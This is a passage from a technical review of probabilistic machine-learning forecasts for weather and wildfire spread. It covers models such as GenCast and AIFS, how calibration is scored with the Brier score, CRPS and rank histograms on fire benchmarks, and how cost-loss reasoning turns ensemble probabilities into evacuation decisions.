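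### Why squared error was not enough

The first successful weather networks were trained on squared error, and their forecasts grew smoother with each day of lead time. This especially distorts wind, which these networks forecast as separate eastward and northward components. If a 36 km/h wind is equally likely to come from the west or the south, each component averages 18 km/h, and together they make a 25 km/h wind from the south-west. That wind is 29% too weak and comes from neither of the possible directions. A fire simulator using it would spread the fire too slowly and in the wrong direction.

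Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast network had a large bias towards low wind speeds. The bias almost vanished when they computed speed from individual members of a generative ensemble. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, note that networks trained on squared error still gave useful, though smooth, forecasts of many extreme events.

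An easy way to get an ensemble from a network trained on squared error is to run it from many slightly different starting states. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, adding extra noise to the starting states because the usual variations gave too little spread. The ensemble was still overconfident, and it beat the leading physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the quantities they checked. For the highest value within a region, which depends on how neighbouring places vary together, it did better in only 7% of comparisons. A fire network trained on squared error would have the same problem. Running it under fifty different winds would show the effect of the wind, but each map would still be an average over everything else that could vary.

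### GenCast

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It takes the global weather now and twelve hours ago and draws one possible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. Thirty draws in a row make a 15-day forecast. Price and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model so that no place or hour is missing.

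The benchmark was ENS, the 50-member physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On forecasts for 2019, fifty GenCast members had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast's spread was also close to its typical error, as it should be. When Price and colleagues scored regional averages and maxima instead of single points, GenCast scored better than ENS on about 98% of the combinations, evidence that its members are realistic as whole maps.

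Relative economic value measures the benefit of using a forecast to make decisions, on a scale where 0 is no better than relying on long-run frequencies and 1 is a perfect forecast. For temperatures in the top 0.01% for the place and season, with a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents, GenCast's value one day ahead was 1.9 times that of ENS. For tropical cyclones, with a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss, GenCast's advantage over ENS was 11% one day ahead and 106% five days ahead.

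The comparison was slightly uneven because each system was scored against the analysis it had started from, ERA5 for GenCast and ECMWF's operational analysis for ENS. An analysis is the best estimate of the weather at one moment. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) later scored ENS and a retrained GenCast against the same operational analysis for 2023, and the result still held.

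### Scoring a few members against one outcome

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) switched from diffusion to training directly on the CRPS. For each past date, copies of the network start from the same weather but with different random noise, and the loss compares their forecasts with the single analysis of the weather at the later time. The version with a 30 km grid uses only two copies to save computing.

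The two-member loss has a flaw that doesn't show up in the wind example. If one member matches the observed value exactly, the loss is zero wherever the other member is, so training doesn't keep the other from drifting away. Lang and colleagues fixed this by giving the uncorrected CRPS a 5% weight in the loss. When one member is exact, the loss is then 1.25% of the other's distance from the observed value, which is enough to prevent the drift.

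Lang and colleagues compared a 50-member AIFS ensemble with the physics-based ensemble, by then on a 9 km grid, over eight months of 2024. AIFS forecasts were 5 to 20% better for most upper-air variables, but sometimes worse high in the atmosphere, at 100 hPa and above. The AIFS ensemble also spread too widely outside the tropics. The researchers suspect the cause is the starting states, which ECMWF makes more different from one another to suit the physics-based model, whose errors are larger.

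Google DeepMind's functional generative network, described by Alet and colleagues, also trains on two members per case. Its layers receive 32 random numbers, which alone determine how members from the same network differ across the globe. Four separately trained networks supply 14 members each, so the ensemble also reflects uncertainty about which network is right.

| | GenCast | AIFS (30 km version) | Functional generative network |
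|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Diffusion | CRPS, two members | CRPS, two members, four networks |
| Members tested | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Main comparison | Better than ENS on 97.4% of targets | 5–20% better than ENS on most upper-air variables | Better than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average |
| One 15-day forecast | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | Just under 1 minute |

The three times come from different chips, but their order makes sense because a diffusion model runs its network many times per step, while the others run theirs once. Alet and colleagues also report that their model beat ENS. Its forecasts had the same economic value as GenCast's for extreme heat and more for extreme wind. Its three-day forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts.

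The functional generative network got the joint distribution largely right although its loss scores each place separately. It beat GenCast on regional averages by 8.7%. The loss does not guarantee this result, since a model that drew every place independently could also minimise it. Alet and colleagues think the network learned the joint distribution because 32 random numbers have to produce all the variation in 87 million outputs, and the easiest way to do that is to move related places together. They also suspect that 32 was slightly too few, as some forecasts show faint honeycomb patterns. The design suits a shift in the wind, which moves a whole fire front together, better than it suits embers, which may or may not land at a dozen separate places. A fire version would therefore need its own test of which places burn together.

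### What forecasters run in late 2026

The AIFS ensemble went into regular service in 2025. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report gains of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. However, the physics-based ensemble still forecasts wind speed ten metres above the ground better when measured against weather stations, and most fire models use this wind. In April 2025, a storm dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps. Both ensembles warned of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and AIFS underestimated it more. Its 30 km grid is a likely reason. One grid cell is about as large as the whole area of a WRF-SFIRE run in the training data of Shaddy and colleagues, so AIFS cannot resolve the wind in a canyon.

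Version 2 replaced it on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* describes 51 members run four times a day, out to 15 days. On the same day, ECMWF stopped running the outside networks it had been trying, including GraphCast. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs an AI ensemble that uses 9% as much computing as its physics-based one, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports a gain of about a day of skill. A 62-member mixture, half AI and half physics, beats both ensembles. The mixture probably works because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, which would be a reason to try combining fire simulators and fire networks too.

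Google's WeatherNext 2 is the functional generative network in service, and its ensemble has 64 members. Google added its successor, WeatherNext 3, to Search and Maps in September 2026 (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

### Ensembles for fire weather and for wind

In *Comparative Analysis of Ensemble and Deterministic Models for Fire Weather Index (FWI)*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested what an ensemble adds for fire agencies in British Columbia and Alberta. They compared three physics-based ensembles (ENS with 50 members, the American one with 30 and the Canadian one with 20) with ECMWF's high-resolution deterministic forecast. For the fire seasons of 2021 to 2023, they converted every member into the daily ratings of the Canadian Fire Weather Index System, which describe how dry the fuel is and how readily fire would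 spread, and checked them against ratings computed from ERA5.

ENS was the best of the three ensembles. The deterministic forecast was more accurate than a typical single member, as expected when single draws are scored point by point. Beyond about five days, the ensemble's mean and median generally beat the deterministic forecast. Pooling all 100 members helped most at 10 to 15 days.

The Initial Spread Index, the rating that matters most for spread, was the hardest to forecast. It combines wind with the dryness of fine fuel. After seven to ten days, errors in the other ratings tended to level off at those of a forecast from long-term averages, but errors in the Initial Spread Index did not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in wind and dryness compounding each other. They evaluated forecasts of fire weather, so their results cannot show how well an ensemble forecasts the growth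 of a fire. Weather ensembles could still improve fire ensembles, because the wind, humidity and rainfall in each member are consistent with one another, whereas FSPro draws wind and fuel moisture separately.

A diffusion model for short-range wind forecasts in eastern China, described in a paper still in review in 2026, instead learns the errors of an existing deterministic forecast. Each ensemble member is that forecast plus one randomly drawn map of errors. An ensemble of sixteen members scored clearly better than one of eight and almost as well as one of fifty, and takes about two minutes to produce.

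The model was trained on only 19 months of data, and its forecasts were too smooth to reproduce some episodes of strong wind. The developers attribute this to the short record and a basic network design, but they did not separate the two effects. The forecast errors the model learned also include errors in the analysis, which was off by about 0.9 m/s at weather stations left out of the analysis, where the average wind was only 1.7 m/s. A fire agency could use the same method by training a model on the errors in its simulator's past forecasts, but both problems would probably be worse.

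### Where fire differs

Forty years of weather at twelve-hour steps gives about 29,000 cases, each covering the whole planet, while Cruz and Alexander's review of fire-spread measurements had 1,278 fires. Large fires also cluster in time. Canada lost almost 15 million hectares in 2023, more than seven times its historical average, so a model's apparent skill could depend heavily on whether that year is in the training set or the test set. Weather forecasters have a milder version of this problem. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) explains that ECMWF kept five whole years out of training for a new six-week model, because the events that give it skill happen only a few times a year.

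The fire record also has gaps, because satellites pass over a fire only a few times a day, and cloud or very thick smoke can hide the ground when they do. A network can still be trained on incomplete observations. The newest Google model trains partly on scattered weather stations, according to *WeatherNext 3*, and a fire network could likewise compute its loss only where a satellite had a clear view. But this works only if the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a fire makes a major run on 10% of days, and smoke hides half of those days and none of the quiet ones. The training data then contain a major run on 5 of every 95 days, so the network learns a probability of 5.3% instead of 10%, and its score on those data would not reveal the error.

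Firefighting adds a problem that weather forecasting doesn't have. A network trained on real fires learns how fires end when crews fight them in the usual way. If crews stop 90 of 100 fires heading for a town, the network will give the next such fire a 10% chance of reaching it, which is right as long as crews respond as usual. If a commander sees the 10% and sends the crews elsewhere, the forecast no longer applies. Recording where crews worked would help, but crews go where the danger is greatest, so a network could easily learn, wrongly, that sending crews makes fires worse.

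Errors in the starting map can also be counted twice. A network trained from imprecise fire perimeters learns a range of outcomes that already includes the effect of their errors. If a forecaster then starts each ensemble member from a different plausible perimeter, as is good practice, the ensemble's range will be too wide. Lang and colleagues raise the same concern about weather forecasts and see training from varied starting states as a possible remedy.

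The most promising way to make up for the short record is to train the network on simulated fires, then adjust it on real ones. Weather models also train in two stages, on decades of reanalysis and then on a few years of operational data. The second stage can greatly reduce errors. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when ECMWF changed the analysis its forecasts start from, the old network's temperature errors near the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training that included about five and a half months of the new data removed almost all of that increase.

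The second stage of training has to correct larger errors for fire than for weather. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis both describe the same atmosphere well, while a fire simulator can get a fire's speed wrong by a factor of two. A few hundred real fires might be enough to correct a simulator that is usually too slow. But they would include very few cases of embers carrying a fire across a river, so the network's probability for that would still come almost entirely from the simulator.

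## Scoring probability forecasts against real fires

If a forecast gives a village a 30% chance of burning, neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. A single fire can show that only if it does something to which the forecast gave zero probability. To test the 30% itself, a researcher has to find many cases with a 30% forecast and count how often the event happened. Yu and colleagues could restart a simulated fire 50 times, but outside a simulator the cases have to come from different fires.

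Testing forecast probabilities requires many separate fires, because cells within one fire are not independent. If a forecast gives 30% to a thousand cells south of one fire, those cells will mostly burn together or survive together. The share that burns will be close to 0 or 100%, so the thousand cells amount to little more than one observation. With 25 separate fires, the observed share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 100 fires, the standard error is about 5 points, just small enough to distinguish a true probability of 30% from one of 40%.

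### The chance that each place burns

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the place burned and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every place scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a network makes forecasts for 200 places, each near a different fire. It gives 20% to half of them, and 10 of those 100 burn. It gives 60% to the other half, and 70 burn. The Brier score is 0.16, and grouping the places by forecast splits it into three parts:

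$$\text{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

Here $n_k$ places received the forecast $f_k$, a share $o_k$ of them burned, and $\bar o$ is the share that burned overall, 40%. The calibration term is 0.01, because each forecast is off by 10 percentage points. The subtracted term, 0.09, is the improvement from separating places that burn 10% of the time from places that burn 70% of the time. The remaining term, 0.24, is the score a forecaster would get by giving every place the average of 40%.

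A reliability diagram plots the observed share $o_k$ against the forecast $f_k$. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.7) form a line steeper than the diagonal, so the network is underconfident. An overconfident network gives a flatter line. The diagram tests only calibration. In the example, forecasting 40% for every place would put a single point exactly on the diagonal, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which place to defend. Many papers summarize the diagram with the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and observed share.

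Most cells in a fire map don't burn, so even a forecast with no skill can get a low Brier score. Esparza and colleagues point out that a map with no fire anywhere is more than 99% accurate on the Next Day Wildfire Spread benchmark. Its Brier score is about 0.01. *FireScope* (2025), a study of wildfire risk maps, omits the cell-by-cell Brier score on the grounds that it rewards models biased towards "no fire". This is only partly right, because the true probabilities still score best on average. But nearly all the cells are easy to predict, so good and bad forecasts may differ only in the third decimal place. Comparing the score with that of a constant forecast helps, as does scoring only cells near the current fire.

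In *FireGraphNet*, Paulvannan Kanmani, Esparza and Mostafavi (2026) forecast fire growth over 12 hours and evaluated only unburned hexagons, about 1 km across, within five rings of the front. In five Californian test fires, 1.65% of these hexagons burned, so a constant forecast of 1.65% would have a Brier score of 0.016. Read as probabilities, the outputs of their best-calibrated network scored worse than that, at 0.035, as did those of a convolutional network trained on the same hexagons, at 0.239.

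The two networks' forecasts are useful for ranking hexagons by how likely they are to burn. Average precision measures how well a forecast ranks the hexagons that burn above those that don't, and a random order scores about the fraction of hexagons that burn. The networks scored 0.071 and 0.077, compared with 0.037 for ranking hexagons by their distance from the fire front. Average precision could not distinguish the two networks, although one has a Brier score seven times as high as the other. Rescaling all the probabilities in the same way doesn't change the ranking, so a correction fitted on other fires could probably remove much of the error in the probabilities.

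Counting ground that is already burning also inflates scores. Esparza and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding the previous day's fire to the target raised the same network's F1 score by 44%.

### The size of the fire

The CRPS, familiar from weather forecasting, can also judge a forecast of burned area. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast $F$, and $y$ is what happened, then

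$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average absolute difference between a burned area drawn from the forecast and the observed one, minus half the average absolute difference between two independent draws. It also equals the Brier score for the event that the fire exceeds $x$ hectares, integrated over all $x$.

Suppose an ensemble has members of 500, 700, 900 and 2,100 ha, and the fire burns 1,500 ha. The members miss by 1,000, 800, 600 and 600 ha, an average of 750 ha. The average gap between two random draws from the ensemble is 625 ha, counting the zero gap when both draws pick the same member. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average gap, or $750-312.5=437.5$ ha. A single forecast has no gaps, so its CRPS is its absolute error, which is 600 ha for a forecast of 900 ha. The correction for small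 ensembles leaves out the zero gaps, which lowers the ensemble's score to 333 ha.

One fire is still weak evidence of how good a forecast is. The next table assumes that the ensemble's four members are the only possible outcomes and are equally likely, which makes the ensemble a perfect forecast.

| Area that burns (ha) | CRPS of the ensemble | CRPS of a single forecast of 900 ha |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 237.5 | 400 |
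| 700 | 137.5 | 200 |
| 900 | 137.5 | 0 |
| 2,100 | 737.5 | 1,200 |
| Average | 312.5 | 450 |

The single forecast gets the better score whenever the fire burns 900 ha, but no single forecast averages better than 450 ha. Large fires dominate a score in hectares, so a researcher may prefer to score the logarithm of the burned area.

A rank histogram tests the width of the ensemble more directly. For each fire, the researcher sorts the members by size and notes where the real fire falls. In the example, 1,500 ha lies between the third and fourth of the four members, which is the fourth of five possible positions. If the ensemble is calibrated, all five positions are equally likely, and 100 fires should put about 20 in each, give or take 4. If the ensembles are too narrow, too many fires land outside all the members and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle,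 and if they are consistently too small, too many fires land in the top positions. A flat histogram is necessary but doesn't show that a forecast is good, because a forecaster who ignores the weather and always issues the long-run distribution of fire sizes also gets one.

Lee and colleagues could have drawn one from their 1,000 samples for each of 1,200 simulated cases. They showed six cases chosen at random and reported that in two of them the fire's growth fell outside the ensemble's spread. That is unremarkable if "spread" means one standard deviation, but if it means the full range of the 1,000 samples, growth should fall outside it in only about two of every thousand cases when the ensemble is calibrated.

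The CRPS alone penalizes overconfidence only weakly. The table below gives the expected results when the true distribution is normal and the forecast has the right centre but the wrong spread.

| Spread of the forecast | CRPS compared with a perfect forecast | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single forecast) | 41% worse | 0% |
| Half the true spread | 8% worse | 59% |
| The true spread | equal | 90% |
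| Twice the true spread | 16% worse | 99.9% |

An ensemble half as wide as it should be scores only 8% worse on the CRPS, and a developer could easily make up that loss by improving the centre of the forecast. But a planner who relied on its 90% range would see fires fall outside it four times in ten. A test should therefore also report how often fires fall within the range.

Coverage is a meaningful test only if the ensemble has enough members. With $M$ members from a perfect model, the outcome lies between the smallest and the largest in a share $(M-1)/(M+1)$ of cases, which is 67% for five members and 96% for fifty. *EO-WM* (2026), a model that forecasts how green vegetation will look from space, has five-member ensembles whose 90% ranges hold the outcome less than 90% of the time. A perfect model with five members would also fall short of 90%, so this result doesn't establish the researchers'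 conclusion that the ensembles are too narrow.

### Whole maps

The energy score extends the CRPS from numbers to maps by replacing the difference between two numbers with the distance $\lVert X-y\rVert$ between two maps. For burn maps, this distance is the square root of the number of cells that differ. In the two-road example, a fire burns 600 cells in the north with probability 0.6 or 1,500 cells in the south with probability 0.4. The table gives the average scores of four forecasts over many such fires.

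| Forecast | Brier score per cell | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.24 | 11.0 |
| The right burn probabilities, with each cell burning independently | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| Both areas burn (0.4), only the north burns (0.2) or neither burns (0.4) | 0.24 | 16.6 |
| The northern fire, with certainty | 0.40 | 18.3 |

The Brier score cannot separate the first three rows, because it depends only on burn probability, while the energy score gives the true joint distribution the best score. But if a forecast puts a finger of fire where none burns, the energy score's penalty is the same whether the real finger was 1 km away or 10. Scoring the events a planner cares about is a sharper test. The fire in each ensemble member either cuts both roads or doesn't, so the forecaster can compute the Brier score of the event "both roads cut" over many fires. The true distribution gives that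 event no chance and scores 0, while the forecast in the third row gives it a 40% chance and scores 0.16.

Overlap scores such as IoU, Dice and F1 evaluate only one forecast map. Shaddy and colleagues, for example, scored a single member from each ensemble. In the two-road example, the map of the northern fire has an average IoU of 0.6, regardless of the probability the ensemble gives to a southern fire.

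Overlap scores also depend on what counts as a hit. In *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used eleven models to forecast where fires would be active in California 12 hours ahead, on a 5 km grid. They scored the same forecasts under three rules: an exact rule that required the right cell and time, a tolerant rule that allowed hits to be slightly off, and a combined rule that accepted hits under either. One model ranked first under the exact and tolerant rules but sixth under the combined rule. Another ranked ninth under the exact rule and third under the tolerant rule. They also found that including large areas without fire can mask differences between models.

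Each way a forecast can fail leaves a different trace.

| Failure | How it shows | Scores that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble too narrow | U-shaped rank histogram; the 90% range holds too few outcomes | Overlap scores; the CRPS reacts weakly |
| Ensemble too wide | Humped rank histogram; the 90% range holds nearly every outcome | Overlap scores |
| Right for each cell, wrong jointly | Poor energy score; wrong frequencies for events such as "both roads cut" | Cell-by-cell Brier score, reliability diagram |
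| Score inflated by empty background | Little or no gain over a constant forecast; a much worse score near the fire | Accuracy; the Brier score without a baseline |

A forecast that misrepresents how cells burn together can look like one that is too narrow. If each cell is sampled independently, every ensemble member has nearly the same total burned area. The observed area then often falls above or below all of the members, which makes the rank histogram of burned area U-shaped.

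### What satellites record

Most tests on real fires use WildfireSpreadTS, which Gerard, Zhao and Sullivan published in 2023. It covers 607 fires in the western United States from January 2018 to October 2021, with 13,607 daily images on a 375 m grid. Each image has 23 layers, including vegetation, weather, terrain and fire detections from the VIIRS satellite sensor. The task is to predict the next day's detections. *Advancing Time Series Wildfire Spread Prediction* (Lahrichi, Bova and colleagues, 2025) describes the test procedure, which always scores a network on a year not used to train or tune it. With four years of data, there are twelve ways to choose one year for testing and another for tuning.

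Results vary a lot between years. In Funk's tests, the same method had an average precision of 0.37 on 2019 fires and 0.60 on 2021 fires. Lahrichi and colleagues have since added four more years of fires.

Forecasts are scored against satellite detections, which differ from burned ground. In *DailyWildfireCAN*, Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) stress that an active-fire map marks only where the sensor detected burning as it passed over. Grass that burned out between two passes may never appear, while a log that smoulders for two days counts as fire on both days. *A Trajectory-Based Mathematical Framework for Wildfire Front Propagation in Heterogeneous Landscapes* (2026) compares a simulated fire with VIIRS detections and finds false-alarm ratios of 0.24 to 0.44. The researchers caution that some of these "false alarms" may be real fire that no satellite passed over in time to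 detect.

Missed detections make a network's burn probabilities too low, as do days hidden by smoke. If satellites miss a fifth of the burning cells, a network trained on the detections learns to forecast 24% for cells with a true 30% chance of burning. A reliability diagram drawn from the same kind of data still looks perfect, because the same share of burning cells is missing from it.

The way researchers tune networks on this benchmark also works against calibrated probabilities. Lahrichi and colleagues chose their networks by average precision, which ignores calibration. Much of their gain came from focal loss, without which their network's average precision fell from 0.456 to 0.345. For a forecast probability $f$, focal loss multiplies a cell's cross-entropy by $(1-f)^2$ if the cell burns and by $f^2$ if it doesn't, so training concentrates on the cells the network forecasts poorly.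 Focal loss is not a proper score. For a cell with a 10% chance of burning, the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 31%, even without the extra weight they gave to burning cells.

### Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

*Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (Chakravarty, 2025) compares three ways to get a range of predictions from one kind of neural network on WildfireSpreadTS. Dropout runs the network 20 times, switching off random parts of it each time. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of values for every weight and draws new weights for each run. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, and Chakravarty also used dropout in each one.

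| Method | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.536 | 0.294 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.525 | 0.283 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.512 | 0.265 |

Chakravarty concludes that the deep ensemble is the best calibrated of the three methods, but all three have worse Brier scores than a forecast of 50% for every cell, which would score 0.25. The results are consistent with networks that predict about 50% for almost every cell. If almost no cells burn and every cell gets a forecast of 52%, the calibration error is about 0.52 and the Brier score is about 0.27. Funk nevertheless cites the result as showing that deep ensembles are well calibrated.

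The training loss would explain this. Chakravarty trained with cross-entropy that gives burning cells extra weight. If that weight is the ratio of unburned to burned cells, a common choice, a cell with an average chance of burning gets a value of 0.5. The networks still ranked cells usefully, with an average precision of 0.378 compared with 0.191 for predicting that the fire stays where it is. Correcting for the weight would probably have improved the Brier scores far more than any choice between the three methods.

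Chakravarty also reports that the uncertainty forms buffer zones 20 to 60 m wide around the predicted fire line, and suggests that fire crews could use them. Funk objects that such distances are hard to interpret when the cells are 375 m wide. The distances may also be in the wrong units. Chakravarty describes the inputs as Sentinel-2 images, with cells as small as 10 m, but the benchmark's images come from VIIRS. The paper lists its smallest example fire as 5.2 acres (2 ha), but one benchmark cell covers 14 ha. If the program took each cell to be 10 m wide, the average distance of 56 to 64 m between predicted and real boundaries would be about six cells, or more than 2 km. With the scale in doubt, the result is not a sound basis for a 60 m safety margin.

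Funk measured a similar boundary error of about 1.4 km, or nearly four cells. To keep the empty background out of the scores, Funk scored only the cells in or within 1.4 km of each real fire. On those cells, he compared the average of three networks with a single "student" network trained to predict how much the three networks' predictions differ.

| Score near the fire | Three networks | Student |
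|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| Chance that a wrongly classified cell has higher uncertainty than a correct one | 0.558 | 0.629 |
| Average boundary error | 1.39 km | 1.41 km |

The two Brier scores are nearly equal because the student takes its fire probabilities unchanged from one of the three networks. The comparison therefore shows only that averaging three networks gained little. Whether 0.161 represents any skill depends on how much of the region burned. If a fifth of it did, a constant forecast of 20% would do as well.

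The student's uncertainty picks out errors better than the disagreement among the three networks does, except within 750 m (two cells) of the fire, where the disagreement did better. The student had an advantage, because Funk judged both methods by the errors of the network with the middle score, and the student builds on that same kind of network. It would be useful to also test the simplest guide to error, which is how close a cell's own probability is to the 0.5 cutoff.

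Scoring near the fire is sensible, but drawing the region around the fire that happened creates a new bias. A cell that burns is always inside the region, while a cell that doesn't burn is inside only if fire comes close. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of burning and, when it doesn't burn, a one-in-three chance of being near the fire. The score then counts it in 40% of possible outcomes, and it burns in a quarter of those, so a forecaster would score best by giving it 25% instead of 10%. The score therefore favours networks that overestimate the chance of burning. Drawing the region around today's fire, which the forecaster knows, avoids this bias. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues found how much this matters when they replaced an early version of their test. For one moment of the 2020 Creek fire in California, the region built from the known outcome contained 335 hexagons, of which 61%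 burned, while the region built from the current front contained 588, of which 31% burned.

Neither study measures the range of possible fires, because differences among the networks' forecasts reflect only uncertainty about the model, as Chakravarty acknowledges. With unlimited data, well-trained networks would give the same forecast even if the fire could spread either north or south.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* combined both kinds of uncertainty by having each network also learn how noisy its output is. This improved the F1 score for next-day fire danger by 2.3% and reduced the calibration error by 2.1% compared with a single ordinary network. These gains are small. A forecast of danger at one place also does not need a joint distribution.

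### A random model fitted to real fires

*Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models* (Migliorini and Smyth, 2026) uses records from WildfireSpreadTS to fit a model that simulates whole fires. Each cell is unburned, burning or burned out. A neural network sets the rate at which a cell changes state, and the timing of each change is random. A cell can catch fire only if one of its eight neighbours is burning, so the model has no long-distance spotting. The model also learns the probability that the satellite detects a burning cell, which lets it account for the missed detections described above.

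The study used 156 week-long sequences on a 24 km square, 130 for training and 26 for testing. For each test fire, the model drew 16 futures from the first day's detections. The share of futures in which a cell was burning gave its forecast probability, which the researchers scored with cross-entropy, where lower is better. Their best version scored 1.15 when it could use satellite images from the whole week, including the days it was forecasting, and 1.42 with images only up to each day. Both scores are worse than the 0.69 that a forecast of 50% for every cell would get.

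Cross-entropy may make the model look worse than it is. If a cell burns but none of the 16 simulated futures has it burning, the forecast probability is zero and the cross-entropy is infinite, so the program has to cap it. Even with the cap, a few such cells can dominate the average, whereas the Brier score would count each as at most 1. *Data-Driven Modeling of Wildfire Spread with Stochastic Cellular Automata* (2023) used the ranked probability score, a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories, which also limits the penalty for each cell.

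Twenty-six fires are also too few to rank the methods. The runner-up scored 1.58 using images only up to each day, and the uncertainty on both results is about 0.5. Migliorini and Smyth single out one test fire that began as one burning cell and grew large on the sixth and seventh days. None of their models' draws seemed to allow for this growth. A forecast distribution should include such outcomes, but one miss is weak evidence of a fault, because even with a perfect model a real fire would outgrow all 16 draws once in 17 cases on average, or about one and a half times in 26.

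### The Canadian fires

The largest benchmark of this kind for Canada appeared in November 2026. Ettahri and colleagues, at Mila, assembled 2,440 Canadian fires from 2017 to 2024, each larger than 500 ha, on a 90 m grid. The networks predict which ground will newly burn the next day, so they get no credit for fire that was already there. The inputs include weather, terrain, forest structure and satellite images. The test fires come from a year not used in training, from two regions not used in training, or from both.

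The best network, which uses three days of data, had an average precision of 0.352 on the new year, 0.306 on the new regions and 0.259 on both. Predicting no growth scores 0.003, and widening the fire by one cell in every direction scores 0.127 to 0.164. The network has clear skill, mostly close to the fire. Its F1 score was 0.53 within 90 m of the previous day's edge and 0.165 beyond 360 m, where a forecast would be most useful.

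Some of the apparent error comes from the fire records. The underlying maps give each cell an estimated day of burning, interpolated between satellite detections. When Ettahri and colleagues allowed the real fire to be one cell wider, the average precision of a standard network rose from 0.246 to 0.265 with no change to its forecasts.

The benchmark uses precision, recall and average precision, none of which measures calibration. Its networks are trained on an equal mix of focal loss and Dice loss. Both losses distort probabilities, so the outputs need correction before they can be read as chances of burning. Mila says in its WebWire announcement, *Using AI to predict where wildfires will spread tomorrow*, that the models have not yet been validated in the field for emergency forecasting.

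The dataset could still support the test that generative fire models lack. A researcher could train a model on the 1,423 training fires, simulate 50 possible outcomes for one day of each of the 743 test fires, and rank each fire's real growth that day among its simulated outcomes. If the ranks were divided into ten equal groups, a calibrated model would put about 74 fires in each, give or take 8, so even a moderate excess in the lowest and highest groups would be detectable. The results would apply less reliably to other years than the number of fires suggests, because 360 of the test fires burned in the 2024 season.

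## Using the forecast to decide

The decision to evacuate a town with a 12% chance of burning depends on that probability, the expense and disruption of leaving, and how much harm leaving would prevent.

### When a small chance is enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the fire comes, $C$ the cost of acting, and $L$ the loss that acting avoids if the fire does come. Acting costs $C$ whatever the fire does. Doing nothing costs $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

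$$pL>C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule since the 1950s. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking when the ensemble probability exceeds 10%.

Suppose evacuating a town costs 1 unit, being caught by the fire costs 20, and the fire reaches the town in 12 of 100 ensemble members. Evacuating is worthwhile when the probability of the fire reaching the town is above $1/20$, or 5%. The ensemble probability is 12%, so the town should evacuate.

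| Choice | Cost if the fire misses (88 members) | Cost if it reaches the town (12 members) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Evacuate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the most likely outcome the fire misses the town, so a commander with a single forecast would probably stay. Over many such fires, staying would cost 2.4 times as much as leaving.

The same 12% chance of fire can justify different choices for different people. A rancher who would spend 1 unit to move a herd worth 4 should move it only if the chance of fire is above 25%, so at 12% the herd should stay where it is. A map that shows only whether the chance is above 50% suits only people for whom acting costs half as much as the loss it prevents.

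$L$ is the loss that acting avoids, which may be much less than the whole loss. If wetting down roofs saves half the houses the fire would otherwise destroy, $L$ is half their total value, and the threshold for acting is twice as high as it would be if the defence saved them all.

With 100 members, the estimate of 12% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This error matters little near the decision threshold, because staying and leaving have similar expected losses there. If the true chance were 6%, the expected loss would be 1.2 from staying and 1 from leaving.

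Richardson writes in *Predictability and economic value* that the model has obvious limitations. In its simplest form, it covers only a yes-or-no choice and assumes a decision maker who cares about the average result over many decisions. It is also hard to put a price on lives, but the rule needs only the ratio of the cost of evacuating to the loss if fire catches the town. With a ratio of 1 to 20, a commander would accept up to 19 unnecessary evacuations to avoid having one town caught.

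### Allowing for the time it takes to leave

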